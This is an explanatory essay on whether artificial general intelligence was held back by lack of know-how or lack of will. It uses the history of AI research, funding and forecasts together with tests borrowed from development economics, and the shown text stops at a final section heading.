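# Has artificial general intelligence been held back by lack of know-how or by lack of will?

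## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one task or one family of tasks. A chess program, for example, searches a tree of moves and counter-moves, which makes it very strong at chess but useless for drafting a contract. Artificial intelligence became a research field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and its founders hoped for machines as versatile as people. Over the next six decades, the field produced many narrow systems but no general one.

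One explanation for the delay is that nobody knew how to do better. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, wrote in 2018 that most AI researchers of the previous sixty years had entered the field to pursue human-level intelligence, and that they had failed because the goal was very hard, not because they lacked diligence or brilliance. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) similarly argues that general intelligence may be achievable, but only through inventions that nobody has yet made and that are very hard to predict. The paper assessed the models of early 2025, which newer models have since surpassed, but the form of its argument does not depend on them. On this view, more money would not have solved the problem, just as it could not have produced a polio vaccine in 1800.

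The rival explanation is that too few people with money and talent tried. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, has argued that almost nobody had worked on the problem seriously. If he is right, the long failure to build AGI is weak evidence that it is difficult, because a handful of people with small budgets can fail to reach a goal even when it is fairly close. Workable ideas may have gone untested for years because nobody would pay for a proper trial.

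The two camps can agree on many facts about who worked on what. They disagree about what would have happened under different conditions, for example if general intelligence had received ten times the funding in 1985.

The answer affects who builds AGI and how much difference it makes when a developer refuses to. If know-how is scarce, the most able group builds it, whatever that group's temperament, and its rivals want to follow but cannot. If many groups know enough but few want to go ahead, the builder is the most determined group or the one least worried about the risks. A leading developer that stops can delay AGI by years if nobody else is able to continue, but if many others are able, its refusal changes little unless they all refuse too.

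### Know-how, willingness and compute

Know-how, which some authors call capability, means knowledge of methods that would produce AGI and the skill to carry them out. Economists who study growth use the same word for tacit ability. *A Growth Diagnostic of Namibia* (Hausmann, Santos and colleagues, 2022) compares it to walking, which nobody can fully explain in words and which people learn slowly, by imitation and repetition. The paper distinguishes it from codified knowledge, such as a blueprint, and from knowledge embedded in a device, which a buyer can use without understanding it. A published description of a training method is codified knowledge, and a team that has read it may still be far from making the method work.

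Willingness is readiness to aim at AGI and to commit money, people and reputation to it. It includes conviction, which is belief in a method strong enough to fund it before anyone has proved that it works. Conviction is hard to distinguish from know-how, because a backer who turns out to be right may have understood something that others missed or may simply have been lucky. Outsiders can rarely tell which before the result is known, so it seems safer to class conviction with willingness.

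Compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, is best treated as a third factor, though both sides sometimes count a shortage of it as evidence for their own explanation. Any claim about it needs a date, because for decades no sum of money could buy enough. A government that spent its entire budget on computers in 1965 could not have assembled what a single laboratory used half a century later, because the chips did not exist and nobody knew how to make them. AI researchers were held back in those years by what chip-makers could not yet do. Once enough compute is for sale, a shortage is partly a matter of will, since people could buy more machines and choose not to.

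A group is able to build artificial general intelligence if it has the know-how and can get the compute. Swimming across a cold lake illustrates the four combinations of ability and willingness.

| | At the lake | Building AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Able and willing | A strong swimmer crosses every morning | A group has methods and compute, and goes ahead |
| Able and unwilling | A strong swimmer feels the water and stays on the shore | A group could go ahead and declines, out of doubt, thrift or caution |
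| Unable and willing | A keen beginner sets out and has to turn back | A group has money and ambition but no method that works |
| Unable and unwilling | A non-swimmer has no wish to get wet | A group has neither the methods nor the interest |

Building AGI takes both know-how and will, so the fact that the twentieth century ended without it does not show which was missing, or whether both were. Each also affects the other. People seldom attempt what they do not expect to achieve, so a lack of know-how weakens the will to try. Without trying, they do not learn how, so a lack of will also keeps know-how down.

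### What a binding constraint is

The binding constraint is the input whose increase would speed progress most at a given time. How clearly this definition singles out one input depends on how the inputs combine, as two toy models illustrate. In both, know-how has a value of 2 and effort, meaning the money and labour people are willing to commit, has a value of 10.

In a bottleneck model, progress equals the smaller of the two numbers:

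progress = min(know-how, effort) = min(2, 10) = 2

In a product model, progress equals one number times the other:

progress = know-how × effort = 2 × 10 = 20

Now double each input in turn.

| | Bottleneck model | Product model |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how 2, effort 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Know-how doubled to 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Effort doubled to 20 | 2 | 40 |

The 2 and the 20 are in different units, so only changes within a column are meaningful. In the bottleneck model, doubling know-how doubles progress, while doubling effort adds nothing because know-how is the limit. In the product model, doubling either input has the same effect, so we can't say which one was missing without knowing how much time and money each doubling would take. If doubling know-how took a generation and doubling effort took only a large sum of money, a funder in a hurry would be right to pay for more effort, even though know-how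 is the smaller number.

Hausmann and his fellow economists illustrate the bottleneck with a barrel made of upright staves, which holds water only up to the top of the shortest one. They contrast it with a barrel made of horizontal slabs, where every added slab raises the volume, and judge that economies generally resemble the barrel with upright staves. The horizontal barrel represents adding the inputs together, as in 2 + 10 = 12. This model fits AGI badly because it implies that enough effort could make up for complete ignorance.

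Much of the dispute about AGI depends on these assumptions. Someone who thinks more money in 1985 would have been wasted is assuming the bottleneck model, with know-how as the limiting factor. Someone who favors the willingness explanation can either treat effort as the limiting factor or accept the product model and argue that effort was easier to increase than know-how.

Effort can produce know-how, which favours the lack-of-will explanation, but both models leave this out. Research budgets pay for discoveries as well as for applying known methods, so a low value for know-how in 1985 may be the result of low spending in 1975. Those who blame a lack of know-how can reply that nobody can order a discovery like a building, and that some discoveries have to wait for tools that do not exist yet. How quickly spending produces new methods is a separate question that neither toy model can settle.

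### Tests borrowed from development economics

Economists who advise poor countries face a similar problem. A country may have bad roads, poor schools, costly credit and corrupt courts all at once, and its government can fix only a few of them. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed ranking such obstacles by the direct gain from easing each one slightly, which they write as λ, and starting with the largest. The obstacle that looks worst may not have the largest λ. For instance, very high taxes on foreign borrowing may hardly matter in a country where investors see nothing worth borrowing for.

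Their comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows that the same symptom can have opposite causes. Both countries saved and invested little in the 1990s. Savings were expensive in Brazil, where the real overnight interest rate was above 30 per cent in 1998, and growth rose whenever foreign finance became easier to get and fell when it tightened. El Salvador had a good credit rating and some of the lowest interest rates in the region, and its banks had so much spare cash that they lent to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad sent home more money, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and total investment barely changed. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that investment was held back by a lack of savings in Brazil and by a lack of worthwhile projects in El Salvador.

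Small budgets for AGI research don't prove that the will to build it was weak. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a United States aid agency that uses the method to choose its programmes, warns in its *Constraints Analysis* that a low quantity of credit may mean either that lenders are holding back or that borrowers have no use for it. Likewise, low spending on general intelligence could mean that patrons were timid or that researchers had nothing worth funding to show them.

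Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) explain how to apply the approach in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*. They call the paper a "mindbook" because it suggests how to think about a country's constraints rather than giving step-by-step instructions. MCC takes four tests from it. Is the price of the scarce input high? Does growth move when the supply of the input changes? Do people go to trouble and expense to get round the shortage, as firms do when they invest in pumping their own water? Do those who depend heavily on the input fare worse than those who can manage without it?

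These economists were all writing about national economies. Applying their tests to AI is this report's idea, not theirs. Two of the tests seem to carry over best.

One test is whether progress jumps when an input increases. Santos and Hani's *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* reports that schooling in Ghana expanded greatly after 1970 but income per head stagnated, while Thailand added less schooling and grew much richer. More years in class were evidently not what Ghana most lacked. Those years may not have produced more skill either, since the paper also reports that many pupils in poor countries learned very little. For AI, the most useful episodes are those in which one input rose and the other did not change. If much more money is spent on the same methods and yields little, that suggests a lack of know-how. Sometimes a known method suddenly does much better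 because somebody pays to run it at a larger scale. In that case, the shortage was of willingness if anyone could have bought that scale earlier, and of compute if no one could.

Rodrik (2013) adds in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* that a constant cannot explain a change. If AI advanced slowly for decades and then quickly, whatever held it back must have eased at about the time progress sped up, which rules out any condition that was the same before and after.

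The other test compares those who have plenty of one input and little of the other. Hahn's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* reproduces Hausmann's example of animals in the Sahara. Camels, which need little water, are common there and hippopotamuses are rare, so water is probably what limits animal life. The AI counterparts are rich projects with weak methods and poor projects with good ones. If rich projects keep failing and small teams with a better idea overtake them, know-how was the scarce input. If small teams have sound ideas but get nowhere until they find a patron, willingness was scarce. The test cannot separate the two explanations if only groups with plenty of both inputs succeed.

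Rodrik also used the camels to argue that asking successful firms about their main problems can mislead, because the survivors are the firms best adapted to the shortage. Hahn was not fully persuaded, and suspected that a camel would still worry about water. Rodrik's caution still applies to what AI researchers say. Those who spent a career on general intelligence with hardly any money had to choose approaches that needed little of it, and they may have been poor judges of what a large budget could do.

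The evidence will be rougher for AI than for countries. Economists can compare dozens of economies, whereas AI has one history, in which money, compute and methods often grew together. Progress towards AGI also has no agreed unit, so the tests have to rely on intermediate achievements. Even for countries, Rodrik concedes that an analyst can never be sure of having found the right constraint. He defends the method because it requires anyone who recommends a remedy to say which constraint it presupposes and to produce evidence that the constraint binds. MCC usually finds two or three binding constraints in a country.

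The binding constraint can also change over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis stopped it in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues read the crisis as a sign that weak institutions, tolerable at a lower income, had become the constraint. In the bottleneck model, if know-how rises from 2 to 12 while effort stays at 10, progress rises to 10 and stops there because effort is now the constraint. Lack of know-how may therefore have held AGI back in 1960 and lack of will in 2015, or the other way round, so any claim about which was missing should specify the period.

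## Who has aimed at general intelligence since 1956, and why many stopped

In his 2018 essay *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Brooks argues that AI researchers have aimed at general intelligence all along. If they had never aimed at it, the long wait for it would tell us little about how hard it is. He wrote the essay largely for journalists who had noticed a few small groups calling their work "AGI" and concluded that a real push for human-level machines was only just beginning.

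He writes that general intelligence remained researchers' ultimate interest even when their results were narrow. By his count, thousands of people have worked for 62 years, putting in about a million person-years of research. He argues that if so much work brought the field nowhere close, the goal itself must be difficult, and a new group announcing the same goal is no reason to expect success soon.

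Brooks also explains why so much of the work looked narrow. In the early 1960s, computers could barely take in images. A researcher had to take a photograph, make a print, attach it to a drum and turn the drum past a single light sensor. People therefore picked problems that needed no eyes or hands, such as games, algebra and typed word problems. Many moved on to the "blocks world", a simulated tabletop where a program might plan how to stack blocks or answer questions about them. They chose it as a way to make progress, with the tools they had, on problems they thought general intelligence would also pose.

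One of his examples of sheer difficulty is the attempt to simulate how animals behave, which he joined in the late 1980s as part of a breakaway group. Biologists have mapped the connections among all 302 neurons of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but in 2018 nobody could yet simulate much of what the worm does. The researchers had the will, almost thirty years and a complete wiring diagram, but they still did not know how to do it.

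### What the founders thought was missing

The founders' writings support Brooks's account of motive. In a 1948 report, unpublished until 1970, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of the digital computer, discussed a machine that would fully imitate a person. By Brooks's account, Turing suspected that the sensors and motors of the day were too poor and proposed starting with games, codes, translation and mathematics. In 1950 Turing estimated that sixty programmers working for fifty years, or 3,000 programmer-years, would be enough to make a machine that could think as well as a person by 2000. Brooks's million person-years is more than 300 times that.

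The name "artificial intelligence" comes from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They admitted that existing computers might be too slow and too small, but wrote that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They were describing a lack of know-how, at a time when the field did not yet have a budget.

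Early AI researchers were probably right that they lacked know-how and wrong that their machines were powerful enough. In 1961, Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match a person in fairly broad areas (Muehlhauser 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*). A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast. Researchers who greatly underestimate the compute they need can't tell a bad method from a good one running on too small a computer. Some of what looked like missing know-how in those years may have been missing compute.

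Shannon, who founded information theory, was more cautious than his co-authors. Muehlhauser quotes him as writing in 1963 that even if engineers had as many circuit elements as the brain has neurons, they would not know how to connect them. Shannon expected components to shrink quickly and thought the design would be the hard part. He suspected that the right kind of machine would spread each function over many components, as neural networks do, and would be very difficult to invent.

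### The turn to limited goals in the 1970s

Muehlhauser wrote his review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far to trust predictions about AI. He read several histories of the field and traced many old forecasts to their original sources. He found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

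The optimism was less uniform than later writers have made it sound. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence. Of those who answered, 27 per cent expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42 per cent, expected it to take more than 50 years, until after 2022.

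Discussion of the subject then dwindled. Muehlhauser knew of no other survey of experts on the question until 2005. A collection of published forecasts he examined has only three from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolate the growth of computer power. The compilers may have missed others, since they found many of their entries in their own circles, but three is still very few for two decades.

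The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In the early 1980s, companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one kind of decision. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser judges that this second wave of excitement was about useful narrow programs and hardly at all about human-level AI.

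McCarthy's and Brooks's accounts of these years conflict. Brooks maintains that every AI researcher was ultimately interested in general intelligence. In the slides of a talk, McCarthy (2004) agreed that all the early workers aimed at human-level AI. But AI with limited, industrial goals came along in the 1970s, and he doubted that much of this work lay on any path to the human level. He added that the researchers themselves did not claim that it did.

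Brooks and McCarthy can both be right if Brooks is describing what people hoped for and McCarthy is describing what they worked on. A programmer may hope to build general intelligence for a whole career but spend every working day on a system that configures computer orders. Only work on general intelligence counts as effort towards AGI, so the million person-years is best read as an upper limit.

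Brooks gives computer vision as an example of a large research effort, with thousands of researchers and half a dozen major journals, one of which had published 2,080 articles since 1987. The journal devoted to AGI had published 47 papers since 2009. He offers the comparison as proof that the AGI groups were too small to matter. It also supports the view that AGI was held back by a lack of will, because it shows how little work had general intelligence as its declared aim. The vision research doesn't count as an attempt at general intelligence, even though vision is part of it, because the researchers were working on only that part.

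McCarthy (1998) thought that the change of goals did harm. In the lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he said that slow progress and the demand for applications had led many people to redefine AI. Under some of the new definitions, a human did part of the job that a human-level program would have to do alone. Anyone who adopted such a definition could meet its goal fully and be no nearer to general intelligence. He believed that this held back progress, "especially by students".

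His 2004 slides illustrate the difference with the puzzle of finding a building's height with a barometer. The textbook answer is to measure the air pressure at the top and bottom and apply a formula. But a person could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, lower it on a string and measure the string, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Any number of everyday facts might help. A program that knows only the formula works within limits set by a person. In *From here to human-level AI*, McCarthy (2007) criticized researchers for settling for such bounded problems.

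McCarthy said in a 1977 article, which Muehlhauser quotes, that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs to reach human-level AI. He said this would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. His well-known estimate of the time needed was "five to 500 years". He had already given that range at the end of 1972, reasoning that nobody had yet identified all the main problems, and he repeated it in 2004.

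Nearly a third of the Manhattan Project is a great deal of money and organisation, so McCarthy did think AGI would need a large commitment. The order in his joke shows he also thought that commitment would be wasted if it came before the ideas. In the bottleneck model, this makes know-how the first constraint and effort the second. His hundredfold range reflects the same view, because nobody can predict when a discovery will come without knowing what has to be discovered.

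### Lost nerve or good sense?

Some researchers gave up on general intelligence for a good reason, the difficulty of the problem, rather than for lack of will. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher and historian of the field, says that AI turned in the 1970s from general problem-solvers to expert programs, partly because general systems were very hard to build. The computer designer Danny Hillis found the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology growing explosively when he visited in 1974, but when he joined it a few years later, the methods behind its simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. Muehlhauser, who collected these recollections, reports that all his sources say that by the early to mid-1970s, if not sooner, most researchers had realised how difficult human-level AI would be.

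Funders pushed in the same direction. In the United States, the Mansfield Amendment required DARPA, the military research agency, to favor mission-related work over basic research. In Britain, the government ended support for AI at all but two universities after a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973. Yet Nilsson counts the years from about 1975 to 1985 as a boom, because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Funders had become less willing to pay for work on general intelligence, though by then they had seen many confident predictions fail.

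Reputation mattered too. The AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the border of respectability. Senior researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the height of the expert-systems boom, to warn colleagues against raising hopes again. The caution lasted for decades. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, wrote in its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025) that the community learned to avoid speculating about the future and left the subject to philosophers and other outsiders. Before deep learning succeeded, even many machine-learning researchers avoided the words "artificial intelligence" when describing their own work.

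This caution went along with at least one serious mistake. In a reply to a reader of his essay, Brooks concedes, "We all had decided that back propagation was a dead end. We were wrong." Back propagation trains a neural network by tracing each error back through the network's layers and adjusting the connections that contributed to it. Engineers later used it to train the large networks behind today's AI systems. Those who dismissed it lacked know-how, because they did not know it would work so well. But once they had dismissed it, few of them had a reason to fund the long trial that would have shown otherwise.

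This evidence suggests that researchers first gave up on general intelligence for a good reason, which was that they didn't know how to build it, and that avoiding the problem then became a habit that helped keep them from learning how. The first claim is better supported than the second. Many participants recall running out of ideas, but the evidence that stigma kept good ideas from being tried consists of general remarks about the mood of the field and a few examples like back propagation.

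### Yudkowsky's selection argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and co-founded an institute to study it, gave a blunter account of who was left. In the blog post *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), he describes meeting the head of a funded AGI project at a large corporation. The man had strong credentials, a staff and plenty of computing power, but he was a creationist. To Yudkowsky, this meant that he could not understand how human intelligence, the one known example of general intelligence, had come about. Yudkowsky realised from the meeting that nobody has to pass a test to start an AGI project.

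Yudkowsky attributed what he saw to selection. In the early days, he argued, no one knew that the problem was difficult, so someone as able as McCarthy would take it on. McCarthy eventually realised that he could not solve it. By 2008 someone of similar ability, such as Peter Norvig, then research director at Google, could judge what was within reach and made a career in mainstream AI. That left AGI to people who did not understand the difficulty. Yudkowsky rated the typical person at an AGI conference above the average at an ordinary AI conference but clearly below the leading names, and he allowed for exceptions.

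If that is right, the failures of declared AGI projects are poor evidence of how hard AGI is, because the most capable people were working on something else. The same point weakens Brooks's inference from 62 years of failure. The field's best researchers worked on the whole problem for only the first fifteen or twenty of those years, and their computers had very little power.

Readers of the post mostly attacked its premise that one person can rank the ability of others. The economist Robin Hanson had made this objection a day earlier, and Yudkowsky restated it in the comments. Famous people may strike him as more intelligent only because he judges people by the same signs as those who hired and promoted them. If so, his agreement with those employers confirms neither his judgment nor the famous people's ability. Yudkowsky granted that the objection had force, but answered that skill in mathematics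 is hard to fake in conversation, that he was making only coarse distinctions, and that he would not give up his judgment without a better standard to replace it.

Another commenter called Yudkowsky inconsistent for telling celebrated researchers that they could not know human-level AI was far off, while believing that a short chat could show him who would never be able to contribute. Yudkowsky replied that judging a person is far easier than predicting when AI will arrive. He added that he had only said these people could not solve the problem, and had not denied that they could contribute.

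Goertzel, writing as "Ben G", doubted that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. As an AGI researcher, he had a stake in the matter. He argued that people most easily recognise the kind of thinking they are good at themselves, and that nobody knew which kind would matter for AGI. A scientist whom Yudkowsky called mediocre might be strong in the kind that mattered. This seems to me the most damaging of the replies, because the selection argument depends on the people who left being better at this particular problem, and nobody had solved it, so there was no record to check them against.

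James Miller questioned whether AGI needed the best minds. He wrote that most innovation comes from gradual improvement of existing products, and that AGI might grow out of a service like Google's search engine. Others replied that gradual improvement depends on earlier breakthroughs and that a few brilliant people can outproduce a crowd. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that people who build systems and play with them might succeed at something even if they miss their stated goal, and Yudkowsky answered that one can also learn something by taking apart an alarm clock.

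The post has another weakness that these readers did not press. Yudkowsky assumes that able people left because they saw the difficulty, but they may have left because they feared losing their colleagues' respect if they showed an interest in general intelligence. The two motives look the same from outside. AAAI's description of the field's aversion to speculation suggests that fear for reputation did play a part, which would make the departures partly a failure of will.

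Yudkowsky warned that his description of AGI researchers in 2008 might not fit later ones, since a breakthrough might bring back people of Norvig's calibre. In 2025, Norvig contributed to the AAAI panel's chapter on AGI.

### Why Brooks's history does not support his forecast

Brooks wrote that thousands of people had worked on general intelligence for 62 years, and he concluded, "We are not at any sudden inflection point." He told journalists that AGI was not coming any time soon, so they should not come back in ten years and ask where the promised AGI was.

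A long failure shows that a problem was hard for the people who tried it with the methods and machines they had, but not how those conditions will change. If one missing input is holding back progress, progress will be slow until that input arrives and fast afterwards, and the slow years will look the same whether the input is one year away or a hundred.

Even someone who knew nothing except the length of the failure should not have been so sure. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n years without success, the probability of at least one success in the next m years is

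m / (n + m + 1)

With n = 62 and m = 10, this gives 10/73, or about 14 per cent. The rule doesn't account for how fast compute was growing in 2018, which was a reason to estimate higher.

Brooks looked for signs of change, but mainly among groups that used the label "AGI". He counted 93 publications and reports since 2001 from a research institute in the San Francisco Bay Area. Of these, 36 were predictions of when AGI would arrive, and none had led to a working application. But the institute studied how to make AGI safe, so its lack of working systems was weak evidence of whether others could build them. He also examined a company in Eastern Europe that hoped to find one universal learning algorithm but did not yet know how.

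Brooks also saw little new in deep learning. He wrote that the new networks had the same structure as those of thirty years before, with as many as 12 layers instead of two or three. A reader replied that companies already routinely used networks of around 100 layers. Brooks was right that the basic method was old, but he did not expect much larger versions of it to behave so differently. Neither had McCarthy, who asked in his 2004 slides whether bigger neural nets would bring human-level AI and answered "No".

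To be fair to Brooks, he had been hearing for decades that things were different this time. He told one reader that newcomers always think the goal is close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, cites some support for his suspicion. In a limited set of past predictions, forecasters tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction. This pattern is a good reason to distrust optimistic dates, but it doesn't support a confident forecast of no change.

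By December 2026 the forecast of no inflection had failed. Researchers had come to expect advanced AI much sooner. The same review reports that in a 2022 survey the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, a close relative of AGI, by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, the date was 2047. The abilities of AI systems had changed too. AAAI's panel wrote in 2025 that, even five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system with statements in ordinary English. By 2025 developers were doing this.

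The ten years that Brooks gave the journalists run until 2028, so his prediction about AGI still has a little time left. The outcome will not affect his account of the field's history. Faster progress after 2018 does not show that anyone could have built a general intelligence in 1980. It also leaves open what had changed, since large neural networks and the money to train them both arrived in those years.

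### How many aim at AGI now

The 2025 panel is the best recent source on what researchers want. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, chose 24 experienced researchers for it, including Brooks. AAAI also surveyed the wider community and received 475 responses. About two thirds came from academics and 19 per cent from people in corporate research, and 53 per cent came from North America. Roughly a fifth of respondents were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only a third or a half answered on some topics, so the percentages on AGI may be based on fewer than 475 people.

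*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Given a choice of priorities, 77 per cent preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent preferred the direct pursuit of AGI.

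Both figures measure something besides ambition. The first also reflects doubts about method, since most respondents did not believe in the one that the largest companies were paying for. The second comes from a forced choice, and a researcher who wants AGI very much might still put an acceptable level of risk first. Even so, 23 per cent is hard to reconcile with Brooks's statement that general intelligence has always been the goal of everyone in the field. It is also too large a share for AGI to count as a fringe interest, as it did in 2008.

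In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named a threat to human existence. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up about three times as often. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. This is consistent with most people in the field not having general intelligence in mind from day to day, although someone building AGI could still worry most about fraud.

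By 2025 the goal was prominent enough, as it had not been in the 1980s, for some researchers to argue against it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that people disagree too much about what AGI means for it to guide a science, and that they only appear to share an aim. They want researchers to choose specific goals and to pursue several approaches at once.

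Both surveys drew their respondents mainly from universities, and AAAI observes that the leading models are built elsewhere because of their scale and cost. Companies had taken up the goal years before. In 2018 a reader pointed out to Brooks that OpenAI's website gave its mission as building safe AGI, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, used the term for his own research. These organisations needed investors and a few hundred willing specialists, and they could find both even though most academics preferred other work.

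## The claim that money and effort were missing, tested on well-funded projects

Backers for general intelligence were much harder to find in 2006, when Goertzel gave a talk called *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity*. A singularity here means a period in which machines cleverer than people change the world extremely fast. Goertzel thought one might be only ten years away if people made a real effort. He complained that almost nobody had seriously tried, and in a text he revised in 2010, he suggested that a dozen funded teams might be enough to solve the problem.

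### Goertzel's price for an artificial toddler

Goertzel wanted the money for OpenCog, an open-source software project. Its design, which he had been refining since about 1996, combines several AI techniques, such as logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, that share a store of knowledge. He planned to start with an artificial toddler, either a robot or a character in a virtual world, that would respond sensibly if asked to build something surprising out of blocks. His team would then teach it.

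In 2010 Goertzel estimated what this would cost. He needed 30 staff, most of them experienced programmers, plus a business manager, himself and a long-standing colleague. At $130,000 each, the 33 salaries came to about $4.3 million a year. Computers and an office raised that to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years, and moving abroad could halve the total. He expected to have the toddler within those five years, but said it might take seven or eight. In *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc*, an undated page, he wrote that hundreds of millions of dollars, very well managed, might produce an AGI at the level of a human adult in three to five years. Without a large increase in funding, he expected one between 2020 and 2035.

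He had already led a team of about that size at his company Webmind, which at one stage between 1998 and 2001 had 45 people working on AGI research. He later valued the experience partly because he learned what not to do. This suggests that a lack of staff had not been his only problem, although Webmind's funding lasted only a short time.

By 2010 Goertzel's colleagues had implemented perhaps 40 per cent of the OpenCog design, and commercial projects had largely determined which parts. Goertzel pointed out that 40 per cent of a brain does not do 40 per cent of what a whole one does. That is a fair point, but it also means that a backer had to pay for nearly all of the design to find out whether it was right, because an incomplete version would do very little either way.

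Goertzel had spoken to several people rich enough to fund the work. They were interested but wanted more confidence that it would succeed, and if they asked an AI expert at the local university, they were likely to hear that human-level AI was centuries away. He concluded that the field needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration as startling as the Soviet satellite of 1957, but he couldn't produce one without the money it was meant to raise. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational program based on a large neural network. Investors responded much as he had predicted, although the method behind it was quite unlike his.

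OpenCog never produced the toddler. In 2017 Goertzel's new organisation, SingularityNET, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. That was more than the $25 million he had asked for, but SingularityNET also had to build an online marketplace for AI services, so this was not the dedicated trial of OpenCog he had wanted. OpenCog's developers later began to rebuild the system under the name Hyperon. None of the strongest AI systems of 2026 descends from OpenCog.

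### Deutsch's missing idea

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thought that no budget would have helped. The Oxford Martin School (2012) published an abridged version of his essay "Creative Blocks", in which he argues from the laws of physics that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, including a brain. Yet he saw no progress at all in six decades, and he blamed a false theory of knowledge.

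Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticizing the guesses. Deutsch thought AI researchers were instead trying to build machines that turn experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas. He compared this to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. If he was right, a programmer with unlimited money in 2012 was no closer to AGI than Turing had been, because the money would pay for the wrong kind of program.

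He thought it plausible that only one idea was missing. He reasoned that people can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information needed must lie in the small differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This argument is weaker than it looks, because those differences modify an ape's brain that can already see, remember and learn, and an engineer has to supply those abilities too.

Later progress in AI has weakened the essay's argument. The strongest systems of 2026 learned from examples and rewards, and they do a great deal of skilled intellectual work. Deutsch could still deny that they create explanations in his sense, but he was wrong to think that researchers could make no progress without first adopting Popper's philosophy.

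Goertzel replied later in 2012 that the obstacles were more ordinary. He listed weak hardware first and included the unsolved problem of integration, which is how to make separate programs for memory, learning and reasoning strengthen one another. Both count against his own claim that the field lacked effort, since integration is a matter of know-how and weak hardware is a shortage of compute. But in 2010 he had said that existing computers were good enough for his design. The two statements are consistent if hardware had been the main obstacle in the past and money had replaced it by about 2010.

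Peter Voss, who coined the term AGI in 2002 with Goertzel and Shane Legg, makes a similar complaint about effort. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) write that tens of thousands of people do AI research but only a tiny number work directly on AGI. They count work as direct only if it is an identified step in a detailed plan for reaching AGI.

They also describe a "Narrow AI Trap" that can catch even a sincere and well-funded team. The team has to show quick results, usually by raising its score on a standard test. The fastest way is for the programmers to work out how to solve that sort of problem themselves and write their solution into the program. The score goes up, but the intelligence is still the programmers', and the system cannot adapt to anything new. Academics who must publish and companies that need impressive demonstrations feel the same pressure.

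But their short answer to the question in their title is that no project has yet had both the right theory and enough money. They also say that projects devoted to AGI seldom have an explicit theory that meets its requirements, which is a complaint about know-how. Voss has a stake in which theory is right, because his company builds a rival to large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT. They judged it extremely unlikely that these models would grow into AGI with minor enhancements, and said the models lacked robust reasoning. Later models reason far better. By the paper's test, the people who built them were not working on AGI, so the test probably undercounts the effort.

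### What AGI researchers expected money to do

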